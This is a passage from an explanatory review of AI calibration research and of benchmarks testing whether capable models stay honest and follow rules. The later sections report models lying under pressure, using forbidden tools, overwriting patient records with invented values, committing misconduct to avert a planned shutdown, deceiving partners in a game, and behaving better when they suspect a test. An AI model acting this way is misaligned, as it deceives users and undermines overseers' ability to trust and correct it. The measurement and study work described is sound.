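The calibration term, (p − q)², is zero when confidence p equals accuracy q, which gives a model its best score for a given accuracy. The refinement term, q(1 − q), depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

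| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0925 |
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Model B has a better Brier score than model A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. B's higher accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.15, while its overconfidence adds only 0.0025 to the score.

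The guesser also beats model A, because the refinement term is largest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side. Ren and colleagues define a version of the Brier score that avoids this by scoring the probabilities of all the options, not just the chosen one. If model A spreads its remaining 40% evenly over the other three options, it scores 0.147 on that version, while the guesser still scores 0.1875.

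The refinement term also rewards discrimination. Suppose two models are both right on 80% of questions and both perfectly calibrated. One gives every answer 80% confidence, so its Brier score is 0.16. The other gives 100% confidence to 60% of its answers, all of them right, and 50% confidence to the rest, so its user knows which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

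Across the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, accuracy on MMLU correlated much more closely with the Brier score (0.955) than with RMS calibration error (0.201) because the Brier score includes the refinement term. The models differed so widely in accuracy that differences in this term outweighed differences in calibration. When used to compare different models, the Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy. It is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because accuracy then changes little.

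The paper's appendix shows that the low figure for calibration error depends on the test. The table gives the correlation between calibration and accuracy on the same test, with calibration scored so that higher is better. The last column gives the correlation after temperature scaling, a simple correction of a model's average confidence.

| Test | Brier score | RMS calibration error | RMS calibration error after temperature scaling |
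|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge), chat models | 0.955 | 0.201 | −0.082 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), chat models | 0.992 | 0.479 | −0.070 |
| MedQA (medical questions), chat models | 0.834 | 0.386 | 0.310 |
| ImageNet, image classifiers | 0.985 | 0.152 | – |

On PIQA, the correlation between accuracy and calibration is above 0.40, the level below which Ren and colleagues consider a correlation low. After temperature scaling, the correlation disappears on both MMLU and PIQA. Much of the link on PIQA therefore came from general over- or underconfidence, which a developer can easily correct.

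Calibration error is also a flawed measure, because chance makes even a perfectly calibrated model look slightly miscalibrated. Suppose a bin holds ten answers with 50% confidence, each with an even chance of being right. The share that are right will differ from 50% by 12 points on average. With ten answers at 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, the average difference is only 7 points. Small bins therefore make accurate models look better calibrated than inaccurate ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) found that the relation between image classifiers' accuracy and calibration error could change from positive to negative when the number of bins changed. A correlation of 0.2 in either direction is weak evidence unless it holds for several ways of binning.

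### Image classifiers since 2017

In 2017, larger image classifiers seemed to be getting worse at judging their own accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a modern 110-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. The modern network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the old one. In further tests, calibration error rose substantially with the number of layers when the width of each layer was fixed, and with width when the number of layers was fixed.

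Their explanation is that training penalises the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower this penalty only by raising its confidence. It then becomes more confident on new images too, where it makes more mistakes than on the training images. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities on those images were getting worse.

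Increasing a network's size made it less calibrated, and so did adding batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training, or weakening weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Developers had adopted the last two changes because they helped accuracy or did not hurt it.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found that the pattern had largely disappeared. Some of the newest and most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, but this trend reversed on shifted images, such as blurred photographs.

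The amount of training data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared models of one design that were first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate, but after temperature scaling the smallest version had calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The team suspects that architecture, the way a network's layers connect and process an image, matters most. The two families that were best calibrated did not use convolution, the sliding-filter method of older image networks. The families differ in many other respects, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

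Newer classifiers may be underconfident instead of overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the calibration error of current models falls as images become more heavily altered, even though accuracy also falls. Initial underconfidence could explain this. For example, a model with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy has a calibration error of 0.10. If a mild change in the images lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence doesn't change, the error drops to zero. A stronger change would make the model overconfident at the same confidence, so a low calibration error under one change doesn't guarantee a low error under another.

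### Temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

probability of answer i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T).

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Temperature scaling replaces it with a number fitted after training. Suppose the raw scores for an image are 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus". With T = 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their order, so "tank" is still the top answer and the model's accuracy stays the same.

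The developer chooses T using labelled examples that the model has not trained on, picking the value that gives the correct labels the highest probability. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet. The search takes a fraction of a second once the model has processed the examples.

| Data and model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
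| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer network | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Reuters news articles, text classifier | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The text classifier was already well calibrated, so it had little room to improve. More flexible corrections often did worse. One fitted a whole matrix of numbers, so many that it overfitted the held-out examples and raised the 110-layer network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. A single number was enough because most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence.

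The method assumes that the held-out examples resemble the data the model will be used on. If they don't, the corrected confidence can still be too high. In an invented example, a program sorts vehicles into two types with 97% confidence in clear weather but is right only 90% of the time. A temperature of about 1.58 lowers its confidence to 90%. In fog, its accuracy falls to 76% and its uncorrected confidence to 93%. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 84%, still 8 points too high. To fit the right temperature for fog, the developer would need labelled pictures taken in fog.

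*Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) notes that calibrating with held-out examples is sensitive to their quality and leaves less data for training. According to Minderer and colleagues, a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found that methods which improve calibration on familiar data do not necessarily improve it on shifted data. In their own work, Minderer and colleagues found that the model families best calibrated on familiar images were also the best calibrated on several shifted sets. Choosing a well-calibrated design may therefore work better under new conditions than correcting a poorly calibrated one afterwards.

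### Language models judging their own answers

A language model's developer can measure its confidence from the probabilities it computes for each answer, and anyone can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Users of commercial models often cannot see the probabilities, so most recent studies rely on the stated number.

In an early study of self-assessment, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues gave a 52-billion-parameter model its own proposed answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, and asked for the probability that each was right. The model judged its answers better when it saw several of its own attempts at the same question. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The models could partly do both tasks, and larger ones did better, but these models are several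 generations old.

More recent results vary by task. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. The researchers favor the explanation that accuracy changes more than confidence when questions get harder. A single temperature cannot correct this, because hard questions need lower confidence and easy ones need higher confidence.

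To vary difficulty precisely, the team asked models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models then stated the chance that their prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance, so the stated chances can be checked without knowing when any individual died. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. For predictions to within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%.

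| Models | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

Models with almost the same accuracy thus had calibration errors that differed by a factor of ten. Calibration may still be related to capability, because the reasoning models are also stronger in general. Size alone gave no clear advantage, since the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters had a higher calibration error (0.185) than the one with 8 billion (0.142).

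ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some involved spatial reasoning or exact calculation, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Larger models within each generation had better Brier scores. GPT-5 also did better with standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than with low effort (0.141). The newest models were not always the best, and Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

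Because the researchers ranked models by Brier score, at least part of the larger models' advantage comes from higher accuracy. They emphasise that five models scored worse than the 0.1875 a guesser would get, but so would model A in the first table, which is perfectly calibrated. They also say that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, yet its reported score of 0.103 was the same as that of the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6.

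With internet access and a minute per question, one human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and had almost the same Brier score. If each had given the same confidence for every answer, the best possible scores would have been 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for the model. The volunteer's confidence therefore probably separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's did, although one person is a very small sample.

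A model may have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models studied encode well-calibrated estimates of their accuracy in their internal activity, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer. Their stated confidence corresponds to a different, almost unrelated pattern in that activity. Steering stated confidence towards the internal estimate lowered calibration error in every model tested. In principle, this corrects confidence without adding knowledge, much as temperature scaling does. Preference-based fine-tuning can push stated confidence away from the internal estimate.

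### Confidence on very hard questions

If models' confidence falls too little as problems get harder, it should be furthest off on problems they can rarely solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success. Copies of it then worked on the problems for about three weeks with web search and computing tools. The researchers removed eight problems that were already solved and five that did not pose a proper question as worded, leaving 87.

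| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated chances implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With the five bands, the formula above splits the Brier score into a calibration term of about 0.27 and a refinement term of about 0.08. Most of the score therefore comes from poor calibration, whereas model B's came almost entirely from the refinement term.

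The model still ranked the problems usefully. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% confidence or higher, and five of the other 70, so a mathematician could have saved effort by starting at the top of the list. With only nine successes, though, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the solved problems were also closely related, which further weakens the evidence.

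The study's design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will tend to pick ones whose chances of being solved it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. The success rate also depends on how long the model works. Neither effect seems likely to explain a sixfold gap. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

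### Declining to answer

If a model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, it can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues argue that benchmarks should penalise wrong guesses, because a score that counts only right answers gives a model no incentive to decline. The test's net score equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining doesn't change it. A model therefore raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

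The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026 edition) gives enough figures to work out how two leading models respond to questions they can't answer correctly. The figures below are rounded, and some are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
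|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model in the test, but when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but had a better net score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is misleading without the net score.

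In an earlier edition, with different questions, Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.5 the most accurate at 57%, while a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at 17%. The newer edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, but the best accuracy and the best hallucination rate both improved. In both editions, the most accurate model was not the one with the lowest hallucination rate.

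*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions they should not answer, because the questions lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have no agreed answer. Across 20 datasets, larger models were no better at abstaining, and more accurate models were not necessarily better either. Training models to reason at length raised their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. The best models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Telling the models when to abstain helped.

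By contrast, the reasoning models in the life-expectancy test were much better calibrated than the chat models. The two results may differ because a model asked to state a probability must consider whether it could be wrong, while a model given only a question has to notice the problem unprompted. The AbstentionBench results also predate the current models by more than a year, and the Artificial Analysis scores suggest that some developers have since made progress on getting models to decline to answer.

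### Discrimination and unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling changes how confident a classifier is but has much less effect on how its answers rank by confidence, so it does little for a model whose confidence poorly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The usefulness of an image classifier's confidence follows its accuracy fairly closely. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate model with a better-calibrated one in a setting common in medicine, where a program can pass doubtful cases to a doctor for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless it could pass on more than about 70% of the cases. This held for every model family they studied. They acknowledge that a different balance of penalties might favour the better-calibrated model.

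A related skill is recognising an input that fits none of the categories the model has learned. A program trained only on tanks and lorries will label a bus as one or the other unless it can flag the picture as unfamiliar. The simplest method is to flag any input for which the model's highest raw score for any category is low. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that image classifiers with higher accuracy on known categories were also better at flagging images from unknown ones, across different designs and training methods. When they raised a simple detection method's accuracy on known categories, it matched or beat methods designed for the task. Much of the apparent progress in detecting unfamiliar inputs may therefore have come from better classifiers.

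According to Ren and colleagues, researchers usually compare anomaly detection methods on the same model, so a stronger classifier isn't mistaken for a better detector. Ren and colleagues did not measure how anomaly detection correlates with capability, because they found no well-established anomaly detection benchmark.

The link is weaker in language models. The Princeton study of agents found better calibration in newer models but no general gain in discrimination on open-ended tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging an author's age from written answers. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether a judgement was right or tended to be higher for wrong ones. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had given it.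 A short text may contain few clues to its author's age, and without clues even a model that is capable elsewhere cannot rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. But a user who sees only a confidence figure cannot tell whether the task is one where confidence is informative.

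## Are more capable models more honest and less prone to harmful conduct?

More capable language models are more accurate about what is true, lawful and decent, but in most tests of conduct they are not reliably better at acting accordingly. Models of similar ability differ widely in how often they lie or break rules under pressure. This suggests a developer's training choices matter more than scale, although the same model can behave well in one test and badly in another.

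### Knowledge and conduct

A quiz measures a model's knowledge but not its honesty, because an honest model can be wrong and a well-informed one can lie. Testing honesty requires a situation in which the model knows the truth and has a reason to say something else. Other conduct also has to be tested separately from knowledge, since a model may correctly state that an action breaks company policy and then take it.

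Scores on tests of knowledge, such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA, tend to rise with capability, but *Safetywashing* found that more capable models scored worse at resisting the user's opinion. Early models did worse on TruthfulQA as they grew, because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, and later ones did better. A model that repeats a misconception it has learned is mistaken rather than lying, so a better score mostly means that the model knows more. Developers have nonetheless often treated truthfulness tests as tests of honesty.

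### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led *Safetywashing*, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to convince someone else that it is true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so the paper defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to say otherwise.

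One of their examples concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%, so four outcomes are possible.

| What the model answers when asked neutrally | What it states under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last case the model tells a lie that happens to be true. TruthfulQA would give it credit.

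People wrote and checked the benchmark's 1,500 examples. In each, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of prompt, including requests for invented statistics, requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and situations where the model must either admit an earlier falsehood or repeat it. The researchers then ask the question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another language model records which version of the fact each answer commits to, and a program compares them. Vague replies count as evasions. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the researchers conclude that the model has no belief about the fact and do not count a lie.

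Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been truthful, its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. The larger models knew more facts but were more likely to contradict them. If the models were independent, the honesty correlation would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to −0.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

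The scoring rule may exaggerate the negative relation, however, because larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small and a large model both contradict their beliefs 40% of the time, but the small one has a belief on 50% of the facts and the large one on 90%. The small model then lies in 20% of all examples and gets an honesty score of 80, while the large one lies in 36% and gets 64, even though they are equally likely to lie when they have a belief. MASK is therefore good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, and weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

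A model's honesty can also change without a change in what it knows. Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest and truthful before the pressure prompt raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%.

A 2025 study that used MASK's method also found that greater scale and capability did not guarantee honesty, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Honesty differed widely between models of similar size and accuracy from different families. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compares models' numerical estimates about hospital departments under neutral wording and under wording that pushes for a negative finding. The newest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the most accurate under neutral wording but shifted their estimates most under pressure. This second result comes from one dataset and a modest number of models.

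Honesty may not be a single trait either. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measures how often models fake compliance with a harmful request instead of refusing it. Across nine models that MASK had also tested, the rate of faking compliance and the rate of lying on MASK had a correlation of −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

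### Breaking a rule when nothing else works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent will use a harmful tool that its instructions forbid. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission). In each, the agent has two tools for its task. The instructions forbid one of them and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, with a message making clear that the agent did nothing wrong, so the agent must either leave the task unfinished or break the rule.

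Up to twelve messages then press the agent to finish, each more insistent than the last and often from someone more senior. They use one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or the prospect that the company will replace the agent. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The score is the share of runs in which the agent used that tool, so a lapse after 150 turns counts the same as one on the first turn. It measures how well a model keeps to a rule when it can finish the task only by breaking it, not how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Even a weak model can operate the forbidden tool, which needs no inputs, so incompetence is less likely to be mistaken for restraint than in AgentHarm.

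The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool. For the last column, the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left its description and the warnings unchanged.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
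| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered correctly in more than 99% of scenarios, so ignorance of the rule does not explain these figures. Some of the apparent restraint seems to have been a reaction to alarming words, since o4-mini used a tool called "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" far less often than the same tool under the name "enable_direct_log_access_mode".

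Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether this correlation is with safe or harmful choices, so its sign is unclear. With twelve models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, which rules out a near-perfect link between general quality and conduct but not a moderate one in either direction.

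### Developers at similar capability

Differences between developers are easier to see than any effect of capability. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a performance target that they could not meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify, and the agent can edit the files. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 results as apparent data entry errors and overwrote them with invented values. A panel of four models judged each run. In the study's latest version, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most of the twelve models were at 25% or more.

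Model size had no consistent effect on the violation rate. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters committed violations more often than its 20-billion version (36.2% against 28.8%), while Alibaba's larger Qwen3.6 model committed them less often than the smaller one (28.8% against 43.8%).

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in simulated office jobs where they discover both a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to prevent it by misconduct. Misconduct rates differed by up to 62 percentage points. They were highest for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests whether agents follow instructions they come across that are needed for the user's task and ignore those that aren't. Agents with similar success rates differed substantially in how well they did this, mostly because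 some obeyed every instruction they found. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a long simulated business competition among twelve models, in which a model's capability rank did not correlate with its rate of misconduct in messages to competitors.

Some of the differences come from software around the model. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores how often models refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00, but only because their companies' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. The other twelve models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A company could add such a filter to any model without changing how the model itself behaves.

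A different kind of test complicates the idea that each developer's models behave consistently. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms in a simulated world. Three rooms hold food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents who share one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive the others.

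If the informed agent warns everyone and they spread out, two of them must share, and the group can earn 6 points. If one agent goes to the death room and the others take a food room each, the group earns only 5, but the informed agent is sure of its 2. Casey and colleagues count a run as deceptive if the informed agent neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. By that standard, 73% of runs were deceptive. The table compares the results by developer with those of three earlier tests, and gives a range where a study tested several models from one developer.

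| Test | What the percentage counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Examples with a lie | 27–33% | 44–49% | 48% | 63% |
| PropensityBench, full pressure | Runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool | 12% | 11–46% | 68–79% | – |
| Li and colleagues' test | Runs with an intentional violation | 0% | 21–36% | 44% | 63% |
| Four Bridges | Runs in which the informed agent deceived | 59–100% | 6–90% | – | 100% |

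Anthropic's models did best or nearly best in the first three tests, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived in all 49 of their runs in Four Bridges. OpenAI's middle model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the lowest deception rate. Deception did not fall as capability rose within either company's range, and among the Claude models, the least capable, Sonnet 5, deceived least.

Part of the reversal comes from how deception is defined. MASK counts only false statements, but Casey and colleagues put only one of their 392 runs in the category for false statements. In almost all the other deceptive runs, the agent proposed the death room to someone else or kept quiet. The models also differ, since nobody ran Opus 5 on the earlier tests in the table or Opus 4.7 on Four Bridges. And a model may treat deception in a game as part of playing. Still, developers' training seems to shape conduct in particular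 kinds of situations, and a good record in office scenarios doesn't guarantee a good one in a competitive game.

The study also supports the claim that conduct varies independently of knowledge. When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The announcement didn't change what the informed agent knew, only how likely the others were to suspect it.

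### Evidence that newer models behave better

Some studies have found that more capable models behave better. In the Princeton study of agents, the most capable models from each company broke rules least often. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool under pressure less than a quarter as often as GPT-4o. But when Li and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors in nine product families, violations fell in five and rose in four, which is hardly different from chance.

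Whether a violation helps the agent succeed may help explain why the results differ. In the Princeton tests, many violations were also mistakes, such as refunding the wrong amount, so a more competent agent makes fewer of them. In the tests by Li and colleagues and in PropensityBench, the agent succeeds by committing a violation, so greater competence doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

Li and colleagues' scores suggest that GPT-5.5 was far less careless than the older Llama 4 Maverick but no less willing to cheat. Judges rated each run from 0 to 5, and scores of 3 or more meant an intentional violation. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate of intentional violations than Llama (21.2% against 16.2%) but a much lower average score (0.71 against 1.68). GPT-5.5's runs without an intentional violation must therefore have averaged below 0.1, while Llama's must have averaged at least 1, on a part of the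 scale that includes negligence.

### Longer work and erratic failures

Developers want agents that keep working for hours without supervision, and many instruct them not to stop until the task is done. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how this persistence affects rule-following. It contains seven simulated organisations with staff, documents and work tools, and 97 tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment without the required second signature. A program checks whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone.

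Twelve open models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared in an internal document. The rate rose to 43.6% when the team told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure and 8.5% with it. The agents had nearly always seen the rule, and in 89% of a sample of violations they had written it down first. They most often justified breaking it by citing the user's goal.

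Longer runs don't seem to be the main cause of the added violations. The median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41, but half of the added violations came before the agent had received any reminder, so the opening instruction was enough to produce them. Capability alone didn't explain the violation rates either, which under persistence ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter version had a lower rate, partly because it often failed to use the work tools at all.

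These violations look deliberate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures in general become more systematic or more erratic as models improve and tasks get longer. They split a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far its average result is from the right one and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose an agent should refund a customer $100. One agent always refunds $110, so its bias² is 100 and its variance is 0. Another refunds $90 or $110 with equal chance, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. The errors are the same size, but only the first agent is consistently wrong. The share of error that comes from variance, which the researchers call error-incoherence, is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

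On science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, the share of error that was erratic rather than systematic rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was about the same, so harder questions don't fully explain the increase. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the erratic part, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent sending a payment.

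Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure only works on tasks with a known right answer, and they acknowledge that systematic error would dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective. When the only question is whether a model breaks a rule, and it does so with probability p each time it meets a given situation, its error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so the erratic share of its error is 1 − p. Rare violations therefore count as almost entirely erratic and frequent ones as systematic. In Four Bridges, the erratic share is 0 for the three models that deceived every time and 0.94 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which deceived 6% of the time.

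The two findings are compatible because wrong answers on long, difficult problems tend to vary between attempts, while some models break rules under pressure so regularly that a user could predict it. A single test run can easily miss an erratic failure, but it will reveal a systematic failure if it includes the right situation.

### Models that recognise a test

Results in this area assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, and if more capable models are better at recognising tests, their scores will improve even if their conduct doesn't. Suppose two models both break a rule 40% of the time when they believe a situation is real and 5% of the time when they suspect a test. If the smaller model recognises 10% of tests and the larger one 80%, their measured rates of rule-breaking are 36.5% and 12%. The larger model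 breaks the rule about a third as often in tests, though the two would behave the same in real use.

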